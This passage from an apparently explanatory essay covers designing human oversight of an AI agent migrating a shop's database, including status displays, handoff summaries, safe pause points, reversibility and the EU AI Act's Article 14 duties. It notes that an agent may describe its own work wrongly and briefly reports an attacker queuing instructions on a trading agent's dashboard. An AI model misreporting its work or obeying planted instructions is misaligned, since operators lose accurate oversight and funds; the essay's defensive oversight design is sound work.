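The current mode should be visible wherever someone might act on it. For the migration, a display could show that the agent is copying batch 412 of 1,000, can't write to the live site and will stop before the switch. The Navy added a similar display to its drone boats after the accident in California. Because people don't always look at displays, the software should also repeat the mode in any request that depends on it.

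Each handoff needs a summary of the system's state, including what the agent has changed, what is unfinished, which permissions remain active and how to undo the work. The summary should also list pending commands, which the operators of the second Shadow drone needed to know about. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an attacker queued instructions on a trading agent's dashboard, and nobody noticed them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the account. Software should produce the summary from logs and database counts where possible, since an agent that has misunderstood its work may also describe it wrongly.

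A pause is safe only at certain points. If the agent copies 2,000 customers at a time and the database saves each batch completely or not at all, a stop loses no more than one batch of work. Stopping halfway through the switch to the new database is riskier, because some parts of the website may save orders there while others still use the old one. An agent told to stop at that moment should first complete or reverse the switch.

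The plan also has to make actions reversible from the start, because an action can destroy what would be needed to undo it. The shop should keep a backup that the agent can't access with its credentials. Even with a backup, returning to the old database could lose orders. If the shop takes 50 orders an hour after the switch, 300 orders will exist only in the new database six hours later. Saving each new order in both databases for a month would let the shop switch back during that time without losing them.

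### The legal duty of oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. An agent that moves a shop's customer database would probably not fall into this category. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider has to make it possible for the people in charge of oversight to do the following, as appropriate:

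- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule in areas such as policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, a provider could try to meet the requirements with any of the five designs, but an approval gate without a safe way to stop the system would probably not be enough.

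The provision on automation bias may be hard to apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Telling a programmer that people tend to approve too much won't reduce the number of prompts she must answer. Organizations that use high-risk systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

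These obligations do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them from the original date of 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

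### Overseers with less practice

A design with few handoffs gives people few chances to practice. Bainbridge raised this objection to reliable automation, and it applies to a programmer who has watched agents complete 50 migrations and must suddenly finish the next one by hand. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car drove under a truck crossing the highway, and he died.

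One reply is that frequent approvals provide the wrong kind of practice, because approving thousands of harmless commands doesn't teach someone how to restore a database. The Tesla case also involved partial automation, since the driver was supposed to watch the road throughout. It shows the danger of relying on an inactive supervisor more clearly than the danger of having few handoffs.

Organizations can also provide practice outside live work. The shop could have its programmers restore a copy of the database by hand every three months, or take over a deliberately broken migration. A larger company could send all its handoffs to a small specialist team. If 50 agents each need help twice a month, the team handles 100 cases a month, although each agent seldom stops. Waymo's remote assistance works similarly, but the San Francisco power cut showed that such a team can receive too many requests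 at once.

Practice sessions can't reproduce every real failure, and people usually know when they are practicing. Air France 447's co-pilots, for example, had not trained for the emergency they faced. The objection therefore remains strong where a person must take over within seconds and can't undo a mistake. But if the agent can pause safely and the programmer can restore the old database, she has time to look up what she has forgotten or ask a colleague.
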